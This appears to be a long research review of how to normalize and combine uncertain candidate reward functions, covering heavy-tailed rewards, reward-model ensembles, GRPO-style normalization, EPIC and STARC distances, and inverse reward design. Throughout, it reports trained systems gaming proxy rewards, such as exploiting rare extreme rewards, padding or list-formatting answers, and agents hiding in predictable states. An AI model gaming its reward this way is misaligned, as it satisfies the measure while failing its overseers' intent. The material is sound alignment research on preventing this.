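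Asking humans questions also helps only with matters on which the candidate reward functions differ. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) jokingly describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but is unsure which colour that is. This AI could ask any number of questions about colour without learning that nobody wanted paperclips, because all its candidates favour paperclips.

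Demski places more hope in calibration, which means correcting estimates that have proved too high or too low. If plans with an estimated value above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner lowers its estimates for all such plans, and plans originally estimated at about 0.989 now rank highest. This corrects errors that have occurred often enough for the system to detect, but values so extreme that they have rarely occurred remain a concern.

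### Equal spread, unequal tails

Strong optimization can make normalization fail even when no new kinds of situations arise. Suppose the system only draws samples from P and keeps the best. Two candidates with the same standard deviation can still give very different scores to the rarest training situations, because the standard deviation doesn't determine the shape of a distribution.

One draw in a million from a normal distribution is more than about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean. For an exponential distribution with mean and standard deviation 1, the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), so one draw in a million exceeds ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, which is 12.8 standard deviations above the mean. The table adds a uniform distribution, which has no tail, and Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for data with occasional extreme values. All entries are in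 standard deviations above the mean.

| Shape of the candidate's scores on P | Exceeded 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Normal | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Exponential | 3.6 | 5.9 | 12.8 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.6 | 5.9 | 60 |

At one in 100, the t-distribution looks almost normal. At one in 1,000 it matches the exponential, and at one in a million it is nearly five times as high as the exponential. A designer who computes the divisors from a few thousand situations sees little of this difference.

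The result of a search depends on how much rarer values become with each further standard deviation above the mean. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that among normally distributed values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach 5. For the exponential distribution, the figure is 37% at this step and every later one. When two independent candidates are both normal, raising either one gets steadily harder, so the best samples are a compromise between them. With equal weights, each candidate is about 3.4 standard deviations above its mean at the mixture's one-in-a-million level.

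If an exponential candidate replaces one of the normal ones, the compromise disappears, even though the two candidates still have equal weights and equal spread. Among samples with the same high total, the density of the normal candidate's score z is proportional to e^(−z²/2) × e^z, which is a normal distribution centred on 1. So the normal candidate averages 1 standard deviation above its mean however high the total is, and the exponential candidate supplies the rest. At a total that only one sample in a million exceeds, the exponential candidate averages about 12 standard deviations above its mean, and at one in a trillion, about 26.

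A higher weight helps the normal candidate here, because its average stops rising at w₁/w₂ standard deviations, where w₁ is its own weight and w₂ is the exponential candidate's. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that is 9 standard deviations, far more than a million samples would reach. A higher weight wouldn't help against the t-distribution. A one-in-a-million draw from a t-distributed candidate with a weight of 0.1 can add 6 to the mixture, while one from a normal candidate with a weight of 0.9 can add 4.3.

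Clipping, which Xu and colleagues apply at 5 standard deviations in their medical system, limits such contributions. But it also assigns the same value to all outcomes that would score above the limit, even when some are better than others.

### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known form of the best policy in language-model training with a KL penalty. That policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward and λ is the penalty's coefficient, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

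The gain from optimizing a single normalized candidate depends on how its scores are distributed under the reference policy. If they are normally distributed, the best policy raises the average score by 1/λ. If they are exponentially distributed, it raises the average by 1/(λ − 1). With λ = 2, the normal candidate gains 0.5 and the exponential one gains 1. With λ = 1.1, the gains are about 0.9 and 10. At λ = 1, the normal candidate gains 1, but the exponential candidate's gain becomes infinite and the formula no longer defines a policy. In a mixture of independent candidates, an exponential candidate reaches this point when λ falls to its weight. A designer who tests a penalty on well-behaved candidates and then lowers it slightly could therefore see a far larger gain on an exponential candidate than they saw in testing.

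No KL penalty is strong enough to stop a policy from exploiting a candidate whose rewards are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the t-distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. The policy can therefore behave like the reference policy nearly all the time and occasionally produce a situation to which the candidate gives an extreme reward.

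Suppose t-distributed scores have no upper limit and the policy must achieve an average gain of 10 standard deviations. It can produce situations that score at least 1,000, which have a probability of about two in ten billion, 1% of the time. The KL divergence is only 0.17. Or it can produce situations that score at least a million once in 100,000 times, for a divergence of 0.0003. Still higher scores, produced more rarely, can make the divergence arbitrarily small. A normally distributed candidate would need a divergence of at least 50 for the same gain.

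The policy's average score barely changes under candidates without such extreme scores, because 99.999% of its behaviour is unchanged. If the heavy tail consists of error, the policy gets an enormous reward but is about as useful as it was before training, which alignment researchers call catastrophic Goodhart. If the heavy tail reflects real value, the same policy could be excellent, but the KL penalty is the same in both cases. A chi-squared penalty limits such gains more strongly. When the candidate's variance on P is finite, a gain of 10 standard deviations requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 100.

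Real language models write answers of limited length from a finite vocabulary, so their rewards have a largest value and their gains are finite. This bound helps little if the reward function assigns that largest value by mistake.

### Evidence from learned ensembles

An ensemble of reward models is a mixture with equal weights, so experiments on ensembles partly test how a normalized mixture behaves under strong optimization. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, came closest to normalizing on training data. They learned rewards from artificial comparisons based on a known true reward, froze the reward model, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Then they compared the new agent's true reward with that of the original agent, which had learned alongside the reward model.

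Their clearest example is a 20-by-20 grid split into two rooms by a wall across the middle with a gap two squares wide. The agent earns reward for staying in one of the rooms. The original agents mostly stayed there, so there was little data on the other room, and single reward networks sometimes assigned spuriously high rewards to it. With a single network, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With an ensemble of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same either way, so anyone who looked only at them would have missed the difference.

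McKinney and colleagues trained each of the five networks on a random resample of the comparisons. They normalized each network separately, using a running mean and standard deviation over the transitions (single steps from one state to the next) sampled during reward learning. They froze these statistics before training the new agents, and used the average of the five normalized outputs as the reward. This is nearly the standard procedure, and it worked under a severe distribution shift.

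This may be because averaging divides a false peak in one network by five. If all five networks give the best square in the right room a normalized reward of 2, such a peak must exceed 10 to raise the average at its location above 2 when the other four networks are neutral there. False peaks in separately trained networks tend to fall in different places, and presumably few in this small world were that high. In the running example, B easily passed the corresponding threshold because nothing limited y.

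McKinney and colleagues also found a failure that they did not test ensembles against. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 and varied the original agent's training from one million steps to eight million. Longer training improved the original agents but made the new ones worse. The researchers suspect that, with longer training, almost all the comparisons showed good running, so the reward model learned little about how an untrained agent should improve. Longer training did not have this effect in a simpler grid world.

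Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models help language models, but only to a degree. Each ensemble had five reward models, which differed either in their pretraining seeds or only in their fine-tuning seeds. When the largest of these models were used to pick the best of several summaries, a much larger reward model scored the pick higher than an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Averaging the scores did about as well as more cautious ways of combining them. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further, and with single models the larger model's reward often fell while the training objective kept rising. This happened least often with separately pretrained ensembles.

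But some failures persisted with every ensemble. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, compared with only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when optimized for quality. When optimized for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because fewer claims leave fewer chances for error. The members of the ensemble largely shared these biases. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

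Two of their examples show different kinds of error in an ensemble. In one, a single reward model gives a positive score to an off-topic reply, and the average corrects it. This kind of error can grow until one model dominates the average, so the models' scales matter a great deal. In the other, every model gives a high score to a long-winded reply that doesn't answer the question. Scales are irrelevant here, because if every model scores a bad reply above a good one, so does every weighted sum with positive weights, whatever the divisors.

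Eisenstein and colleagues also don't test normalization. Comparisons don't fix a reward model's offset, so the median or minimum of several models' scores would be meaningless without some adjustment. They therefore added a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each compared pair towards a sum of zero, which aligns the models' offsets. In describing how they built the ensembles, they mention no step that equalizes the spread of scores.

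Errors can also be partly correlated, which falls between an error in only one member and an error shared by all members. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation c, the average of n members has error variance σ²[c + (1 − c)/n]. Averaging five members cuts the typical error by more than half if c = 0, but by only 23% if c = 0.5. With c = 0.5, even infinitely many members would cut it by only 29%.

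Monteiro Paes and colleagues published a theorem in May 2026 that covers the case where the reward models' errors are uncorrelated. Suppose n reward models are drawn independently from some training process, all rewards are bounded, and the expected score for each answer equals its true reward. If a policy maximizes the models' average reward under a KL penalty, its true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward as n grows, and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

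The proof first bounds the loss in true reward by a constant times the true reward's standard deviation times the ensemble's root-mean-square error, both under the reference policy. It then shows that averaging n independent, unbiased models divides that error by √n. So the theorem measures error on the same distribution that normalization uses, and the constant has to account for all the effects of the policy moving away from that distribution.

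Strong optimization affects the theorem's guarantee through the constant, which is at most e^(2B/λ)/λ if rewards lie between −B and B. With B = 1, this limit is about 7 at λ = 1 and about 5 billion at λ = 0.1. An ensemble would need roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ times as many members to offset the difference. A second bound, based on the reference policy's least likely answer, can be smaller, but it is also extremely large for long texts. The theorem explains why averaging helps when the penalty is strong, but when the penalty is weak, its guarantee is vacuous for any ensemble that someone could actually train.

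Lists and long summaries violate the assumption that the models are right on average. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work, and their experiments compare ways of optimizing a single reward model and don't test ensembles. They also describe a plausible source of large errors, which is the same gap in the data as with poems and recipes. If people never compare helpful answers with refusals, a reward model can add any constant M to the rewards for helpful answers and subtract it from the rewards for refusals without fitting the data any worse.

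Normalizing on P would change this error but would not fix it. Suppose the two groups are equally common, scores within each have a standard deviation of 1, and M is 10. The overall standard deviation is then about 10, so normalization shrinks the spurious gap between the groups from 20 to 2, but it also shrinks every real difference within a group to a tenth of its size. Even a model that had learned people's preferences perfectly within each group would contribute little to the mixture beyond an arbitrary bonus or penalty for refusals.

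None of these experiments isolates the effect of normalization. McKinney and colleagues normalized every member but didn't test the ensemble without normalization, and Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles with single models without varying the members' scales. The ensemble members also came from the same training procedure and had equal weights, so no member was likely to resemble B or C, whose spread on the training data came from something that barely varied. The experiments show that averaging similar models dilutes individual mistakes and preserves shared ones. They don't measure how often dividing by a scale computed on training data makes an unlikely candidate dominant in a real system.

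## Measuring spread on a different distribution

A designer can measure the mean and spread used for normalization over any situations that the candidates can score, not only those in the training distribution P. Each choice sets a different trade-off between task quality x and the side effect y. With weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, normalizing on P gives a mixture of about x + 0.5y, so the system will give up to half a unit of task quality for one more unit of side effect.

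### Expected deployment situations

The most direct alternative is to collect or simulate situations like those in deployment and compute the divisors from them. In the running example, y has a spread of 10 in deployment, which raises B's divisor from about 0.01 to 0.5. The mixture becomes about 0.9x + 0.01y, and B's influence in deployment is 0.1, the same as its weight. In the earlier choice between a familiar option that does the task well and a novel one with a side effect of 10, the system now picks the familiar option. It would pick the novel one only if the side effect exceeded about 180.

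This works only as well as the forecast. If the designer expects y to have a spread of 1 and it turns out to be 10, B's influence is 0.98, slightly more than A's. If the designer expects 100 instead, B's influence is 0.01, a tenth of its weight, and B has almost no effect on what the system chooses. The forecast is also circular, because the deployment distribution depends on what the system chooses, which depends on the divisors.

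Averaging over several forecasts doesn't solve the problem. A commenter on Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) considers someone who normalizes moral theories while unsure how large the universe is. If it turns out to be larger than expected, that person will put almost all their effort into total utilitarianism, and if it turns out to be smaller, almost none. The same can happen with B. Suppose y has a 1% chance of a spread of 100 and a 99% chance of a spread of 1. The pooled spread is about 10, so B's divisor is again 0.5. Once y's actual spread is known, B's influence is either about 1, which is more than A's, or about 0.01.

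Armstrong suggested normalizing separately for each possible size of universe, but noticed that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes and more in small ones. Normalizing separately removes the swing between universe sizes by discarding differences in stakes. MacAskill and colleagues rejected normalizing within each decision because it discards those differences too.

### The current policy's situations

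A designer who can't predict deployment can measure spread on the system's current behavior and update the divisors during training. This initially seems to help with A and B. When the policy starts to explore the side effect and the spread of y reaches 10, B's divisor rises to 0.5 and each unit of y counts a fiftieth as much as before.

But the correction lasts only while y keeps varying. Suppose the policy settles on a side effect of about 100 in every situation, with a spread of 0.01. B's divisor then falls back to about 0.01, and the mixture returns to x + 0.5y. Going back to y = 0 would now lower the mixture by 50 points, and better task quality couldn't make up for that because x can't exceed 4.

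In general, a candidate gets a smaller divisor, and so more influence on the next policy, when its values become more uniform. This effect can compound each time the divisors are refreshed. In an earlier example, a system divided 100 units of a resource between two uses with rewards ln a and ln b, and each use received a share equal to its weight. Suppose the system refreshes the divisors, and a and b always vary by the same small amount around their current levels. The logarithm is flatter at higher levels, so the spread of ln a is proportional to 1/a, and dividing by it multiplies the first candidate's weight by a. Likewise, the second candidate's weight is multiplied by b. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and an even starting split, the first refresh gives a split of 90 to 10, the second about 98.8 to 1.2, and the third about 99.9 to 0.1, which leaves the second candidate with almost nothing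 despite its diminishing returns.

In the comments on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Paul Christiano found the same runaway feedback in a related proposal of his own, which scaled moral theories so that one more dollar has the same value under each. For a theory with logarithmic returns, spending less raises the value of the next dollar. This lowers the theory's weight, which reduces spending further, until the theory receives nothing.

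Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built the most careful version of refreshed normalization. For each moral theory, their system learns the expected future value of every action, assuming the shared policy makes all later choices. It computes the variance of those values across the actions available in a state, averages this over the states the policy visits, and divides the theory's values by the square root of that average. Ecoffet and Lehman derive this divisor by giving every theory the same voting budget, where a vote of size v uses v² of the budget and votes must be proportional to the theory's preferences. Each theory's votes then equal its preferences divided by this spread. The proof assumes a fixed sequence of states, although in practice the policy affects which states come next.

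Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which the policy never settles. Two theories have equal credence, and the agent goes left or right, then makes a second decision. The first theory values right 100 points above left, and the second theory does the reverse. If the agent goes left, the options in the second decision differ by 4 points under the first theory and by 20 under the second. While the policy goes left, the average variance across the two decisions is therefore 1,252 for the first theory and 1,300 for the second. The first theory has the smaller divisor, so its preference for right outweighs the second theory's preference for left, and the policy switches to going right. The figures are then reversed, so the policy switches back to left, and the cycle repeats forever. A policy that picked left half the time would be stable, but their algorithm produces only deterministic policies.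 In their own experiments, the divisors did settle.

Their method also lets actions that the system never takes affect the result. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit five people unless the agent diverts it towards one. Under utilitarianism, which counts every harm, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5. Under the deontological theory in this example, which counts only harms the agent causes, they score −1 and 0. If this were the only decision, each theory's normalized gap would be 2, and the theory with more credence would win. Ecoffet and Lehman then add a "doomsday" action that scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. The normalized gap between the original two options shrinks to about 0.03 for utilitarianism and 0.22 for deontology, so utilitarianism now needs about 89% of the credence to win.

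Both theories reject the doomsday action, so deleting it works here. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the action would have to be restored if a third theory with even a little credence favoured it.

Recent training methods often measure spread over a much smaller set, the handful of outputs that a model has just produced for one prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) adds up the rewards for each output, then normalizes the totals within the group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each reward separately before adding. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each is scored on two yes-or-no rewards. Under GRPO, totals of 0 and 1 give the same normalized scores, about −0.7 and 0.7, as totals of 0 and 2. With separate normalization, totals of 0 and 2 give about −1.4 and 1.4, so an answer that is better on both rewards has a stronger effect on training. But even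 with the rewards on equal scales, if one was much easier to earn than another, the model often concentrated on the easier one regardless of their weights.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used separate normalization to train FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Training only for aesthetic appeal lowered faithfulness to the prompt by 1.1%, and training only for faithfulness lowered the appeal score by 2.5%. Training for both raised faithfulness by 10.5% and appeal by 3.5%. A follow-up paper, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, reports that during training on a learned preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. Changing the reward's scale can't fix this problem, because the reward itself is wrong.

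Normalizing within a group that small also removes information about stakes. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups of answers, one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by the spread makes the two groups look the same, although the second group's answers are nearly equal in quality.

Some methods normalize a second time, across the whole batch of prompts. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* shows that with a single reward, if rewards vary on only M of the B prompts, this second step multiplies those prompts' scores by √(B/M). For example, if a model has mastered 96 of 100 prompts, so that all its answers to each one earn the same reward, the scores on the remaining four are multiplied by five.

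*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) describes a severe case of this problem. Wang trained a language model to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, giving it 10 points for success and a small bonus for predicting what it would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the task reward was the same for all of them, so the bonus supplied most of the remaining variation, and dividing by the spread scaled it up. Making the bonus ten times smaller made no difference, because the division cancelled its coefficient. The success rate fell to 1% or less at all three bonus sizes tested. The agents had learned to stay in predictable situations, where they could forecast almost perfectly but accomplished nothing. When Wang removed only the division by the spread, performance returned to that of a model trained without the bonus. Wang normalized the total reward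 rather than each part separately, but in both cases, once one reward becomes uniform, small differences elsewhere dominate.

Refreshing also makes progress hard to see. Each refresh subtracts the current mean, so the average normalized reward stays at zero whether the policy improves or gets worse.

### The policies the candidates would choose

In the same comments, Christiano also suggested that a designer who normalizes by the mean or variance should measure them over the distribution "Pick the preferred policy of a random theory" rather than over random policies. To do this, the designer finds the best policy for each candidate separately, collects the situations each policy leads to, and pools them in proportion to the candidates' weights.

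Suppose the best policy for A gives x = 4 and y = 0, the best policy for B gives x = 0 and y = 100, and the system can't achieve both. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A has a spread of 1.2 over the pooled outcomes and B has a spread of about 1.5. The mixture is then about 0.75x + 0.003y. Each candidate's normalized gap between the two outcomes is 3.3, so A's policy scores higher because A has the larger weight. Unlike P, the pooled distribution includes the large side effects that a strong optimizer would look for.

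The balance is less exact when there are more than two candidates. Suppose each candidate gives its own policy a value of 1 and every other policy 0. A candidate with weight w then has a spread of √(w(1 − w)), which is small for an unlikely candidate because its policy rarely comes up. If we divide each candidate by its spread, one with a weight of 0.9 has only about 95 times as much influence as one with a weight of 0.001, although it is 900 times as likely.

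Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* uses the same policies but a different divisor. It divides each utility function by the gap between its value under its own best policy and its expected value under a "random dictator". The random dictator picks a candidate with probability proportional to its weight, then follows that candidate's best policy. The gap doesn't depend on options that no candidate's best policy would choose, or on how many copies of an option there are.

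But this normalization counts the weights twice, as Armstrong recognized. In the example, the random dictator follows A's policy 90% of the time, so A's divisor is only a tenth of the difference between its two outcomes, while B's is nine tenths. The system then multiplies by the weights as usual, which gives A 81 times B's influence instead of 9 times. Armstrong considered some obvious corrections but found that they all make the result jump in certain cases.

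Both versions require the designer to optimize every candidate hard, at least in simulation, before combining them, and this will expose the candidates' errors. If an otherwise sensible candidate gives an absurdly high reward to one strange situation, its best policy will lead to that situation, and the candidate will get a very large divisor. That prevents the error from dominating the mixture, but it also shrinks all the candidate's correct rewards.

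### The best and worst attainable returns

A designer can instead measure how much each candidate's expected total reward varies across the policies the system could follow. The simplest rule divides each candidate by the difference between its highest and lowest attainable totals. Suppose the system can achieve any average task quality from −4 to 4 and any average side effect from 0 to 100. A's range is then 8 and B's is 5.08, and the mixture is about 0.113x + 0.001y. Raising the side effect from 0 to 100 adds as much reward as about 0.9 units of task quality, compared with 50 units when the divisors come from P. This rule also restores the guarantee that a candidate with more than half the weight can't be pushed to its worst outcome.

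Armstrong compared this rule with four others in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Mean-to-maximum scaling divides by the gap between the average policy and the best one. Armstrong finds it the most appealing because an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best. Minimum-to-mean scaling divides by the gap between the worst policy and the average one, which Armstrong considers meaningless. Of the last two rules, one equalizes the variance across policies and the other equalizes the average difference between two policies.

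| Divisor | Same for a utility function and its negative | Unaffected by duplicate policies | Unaffected by irrelevant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum to maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean to maximum | No | No | Yes |
| Minimum to mean | No | No | Yes |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No |
| Standard deviation | Yes | No | No |

Under all five rules, adding a third policy can change the choice between two others, and misreporting a utility function can sometimes lead to an outcome with higher utility under the true function.

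The last column contains Armstrong's main objection to variance. Suppose a robot will work either indoors or outdoors, with equal probability, and will learn which before it acts. It has two options in each place. The indoor options differ by 1 point under A only, and the outdoor options differ by 1 point under B only. If we weight all policies equally, both candidates have a standard deviation of 0.25. If we now divide the outdoor case into 100 equally likely versions that differ only in the colour of a distant star, a policy can choose separately in each version. Most policies choose each option about half the time, so the expected values under B vary less. B's standard deviation falls to 0.025 and its influence rises tenfold, although neither candidate's rewards depend on the star's colour. The best and worst expected values under each candidate stay the same.

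This objection applies to variance across policies but not to the standard procedure, which measures spread across situations. Splitting one training situation into 100 identical ones, each with a hundredth of the original probability, doesn't change a candidate's spread on P.

Minimum-to-maximum scaling has the best formal properties, but Armstrong doubts that the worst possible outcome should matter, because that seems to make a utility function vulnerable to extortion. Mean-to-maximum scaling avoids that problem but requires defining a random policy. If the agent acts by typing the name of an option, for instance, random typing will select short names more often than long ones.

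Both rules also require the true maximum, but a search gives only a lower bound on it. If the designer's search reaches a side effect of 5 when 100 is possible, B's estimated range is 0.33 instead of 5.08. Dividing by this estimate gives B a normalized range of about 15, so even with a weight of 0.1 it can shift the mixture by 1.5, more than A can. Variance is much easier to estimate by sampling, which one commenter gave as a reason to prefer it.

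### A broad, designed distribution

A designer can measure spread over a distribution that gives some probability to every state and action, instead of predicting where the system will go. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this to measure how different two reward functions are. EPIC first removes potential shaping, which is any bonus for entering a state that is subtracted again when the system leaves, because such bonuses never change how a reward function ranks policies. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions over the chosen distribution and reports a distance of √((1 − ρ)/2). This is half the distance between the two functions after each is divided by its spread, so EPIC uses the same normalization step with a different reference distribution.

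Suppose the designer uses a broad distribution that spreads x evenly from −4 to 4 and y evenly from 0 to 100. Ignoring shaping, the correlation between A and B falls from 0.999 on P to about 0.02, and the distance rises from 0.025 to 0.70. A designer who measured only on P would miss this disagreement. Computing the divisors on the broad distribution gives a mixture of about 0.39x + 0.003y, with nearly the same exchange rate as minimum-to-maximum scaling.

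A broad distribution goes wrong when it includes things that can't happen. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove that two reward functions can be almost identical according to EPIC while optimizing one of them is the worst possible policy for the other. A slightly simplified version of the proof starts with a reward function V that matters in some environment, and its negative, −V. The best policy for one is the worst for the other. Let U be a reward function that makes no difference to any policy in that environment, for example because it only rewards the robot for passing through walls. Suppose that U and V are uncorrelated and each have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 over the designed distribution. Now define

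R₁ = εV + √(1 − ε²)U and R₂ = −εV + √(1 − ε²)U.

Adding U does not change how policies rank, so the best policy for R₂ is still the worst for R₁, however small ε is. But the correlation between R₁ and R₂ is 1 − 2ε², so their EPIC distance is ε. With ε = 0.01, the two functions are nearly identical by this measure, yet optimizing the wrong one causes the largest possible loss in return.

Gleave and colleagues proved a limit on regret, but it is proportional to the size of the reward function over all transitions, including impossible ones. That size can be far larger than what the system could gain or lose in the actual environment. In a mixture, the same problem can make a reward function lose influence. V and R₁ rank all policies the same way in this environment, but after normalization over the designed distribution, V has 100 times as much influence as R₁.

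EPIC can also treat equivalent reward functions as different. Suppose one reward function gives an action 1 point if it leads to one state and 0.1 if it leads to another, a second function swaps the two numbers, and both give 0 everywhere else. If the action can lead only to these two states, both functions reward taking it as often as possible. *STARC* shows that two such functions rank policies identically in every environment, but that EPIC still assigns them a nonzero distance.

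The remedy in *STARC* is to standardize more before dividing. Besides potential shaping, it removes any difference in how a reward function distributes reward among an action's possible outcomes, as long as the action's expected reward is the same. This eliminates rewards for impossible transitions. One way to do it is to choose any fixed policy π and replace the reward for taking action a in state s with

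E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

where S′ is the next state, V^π(s) is the expected future reward from s under π, and γ discounts later rewards. The designer then divides by a measure of size, which can be the difference between the best and worst attainable totals. Skalse and colleagues prove that the resulting distance limits regret from both sides. In any given environment, a small distance guarantees that optimizing one function instead of the other loses only a small share of the attainable range, and a large distance guarantees that some choice of policies loses a substantial share.

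Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC's distance had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and the closest equivalent in the new family had 0.856. The distances are harder to estimate in large environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, two reward functions that differed only by potential shaping should have had a distance of 0, but sampling noise produced an estimate of 0.90. The estimate for a reward function and its negative was 1.71.

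These guarantees hold for a particular environment. If the system will be deployed in a new environment, the designer has to standardize the rewards using that environment, or at least samples from it, which again requires knowing about deployment in advance. Even a reliable distance can show only that A and B are far apart, not which of them is right about y.

### Why one divisor cannot fit every distribution

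Each method so far gives each candidate one divisor at a time, and no such divisors can make influence match weight on every distribution. Call the divisors for A and B d_A and d_B. For influence to be proportional to weight, the ratio of the divisors must equal the ratio of the spreads:

on P, d_B/d_A = σ_B(P)/σ_A(P) ≈ 0.01;

on Q, d_B/d_A = σ_B(Q)/σ_A(Q) ≈ 0.5.

A single ratio can't be both 0.01 and 0.5. The same argument applies to any two candidate reward functions whose spreads change by different factors between two distributions.

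A compromise divisor splits the error between training and deployment. If the designer keeps A's divisor at 1 and sets B's at 0.07, the geometric mean of the two ratios, B has about a seventh of its proper influence in training and seven times its proper influence in deployment. In the examples above, one unit of side effect is worth between 0.004 and 0.011 units of task quality under a correct forecast of deployment, the spread over the candidates' preferred policies, minimum-to-maximum scaling and the broad distribution, compared with 0.5 under P. These four agree because they all include large side effects, so their agreement is not evidence of how much the side effect matters. If y measured the amount of spilled chemicals and a candidate penalized it, the same larger divisors would weaken the penalty.

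Recomputing the divisors for every decision would keep each reward function's influence equal to its weight everywhere. But it would also discard differences in stakes and allow cyclic choices, which is why MacAskill and colleagues rejected it.

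## Combining candidates by a rule other than the average

In a weighted average, a large enough reward from one candidate outweighs low rewards from all the others. Changing the divisors only changes how large that reward has to be. A designer can replace the average with a rule that gives more weight to low scores, or less to very high ones.

### A robot that meets lava

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, who is programming a robot to reach a target. She expects it to cross grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and staying off the grass. When the robot meets lava, her function gives the lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it.

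Their remedy is to treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. All she has established is that the function produces good behaviour where she tested it. Suppose that a route with features φ earns a reward of w·φ, and that a robot following Alice's function in the training environment produces average features φ̃. If the true coefficients are w, the model makes the probability that Alice writes this function proportional to e^(βw·φ̃), where β is higher for a more careful designer. Bayes' theorem then gives

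P(w | Alice's function) ∝ P(w) e^(βw·φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every function she could have written. Each term requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z(w). One approximation treats Alice's function as if it were β expert demonstrations and infers the reward from those.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava feature is zero in φ̃ whatever Alice writes. The lava coefficient therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). If the prior treats the coefficients as independent, functions that reward lava, penalize it or ignore it stay as probable as before.

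A robot that plans for the average reward does not benefit from this uncertainty. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the average lava coefficient is zero and the robot crosses lava freely. Likewise, the side-effect terms of the candidates x + 5y and x − 5y cancelled in the mixture.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior and pick the route whose lowest reward under any of them is highest. For x + 5y and x − 5y, the lowest reward is x − 5|y|, so the system accepts one unit of side effect only in return for 5 units of task quality. (Liu and colleagues took the worst case over every reward with a given correlation with the proxy, a much larger set.)

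The worst function can be chosen once for the whole route or separately at each step. Choosing it at each step is more cautious and was much more reliable in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect the small sample was the reason. A single worst function for the whole route has to suit every terrain type at once, while the step-by-step version needs only one suitable function for each type.

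They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experiment had four versions:

- The robot could recognize lava, but Alice had never tested how her function treated it.
- Two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but in the test lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
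- The robot saw only 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and Alice fitted her function directly to those numbers.
- The robot saw the same numbers, but Alice first trained a classifier for dirt, grass and target, then assigned rewards to its output.

The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. In the first three versions, inference with worst-case planning avoided lava much more reliably than maximizing Alice's function literally. Both approaches did worse with the classifier, partly because it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for the target. The experiment did not include a robot that made the same inference and then planned for the average, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the inference and how much from the worst-case rule.

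### The zero point

Adding a constant to one candidate never changes which option has the best average, but it can change which has the best worst case. The familiar option (x = 2, y = 0) scores 2 under normalized A and about 2 under normalized B. The novel option (x = 0, y = 10) scores 0 under normalized A and about 50 under normalized B. With weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the familiar option averages about 2 and the novel one about 5, so the mixture picks the novel option. The worst-case rule picks the familiar option because its lowest score is about 2, while the novel option's is 0.

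Subtracting 50 from B everywhere doesn't change how B ranks anything. The mixture falls by 5 for both options, so the novel one still scores 3 higher. But B now gives the novel option 0 and the other −48. These are the options' lowest scores, so the worst-case rule switches to the novel option.

Subtracting 50 put the novel option at zero under both candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an option at zero under every candidate is always chosen unless another option scores higher under all of them. The zero point is usually arbitrary, so they compared three ways of setting it.

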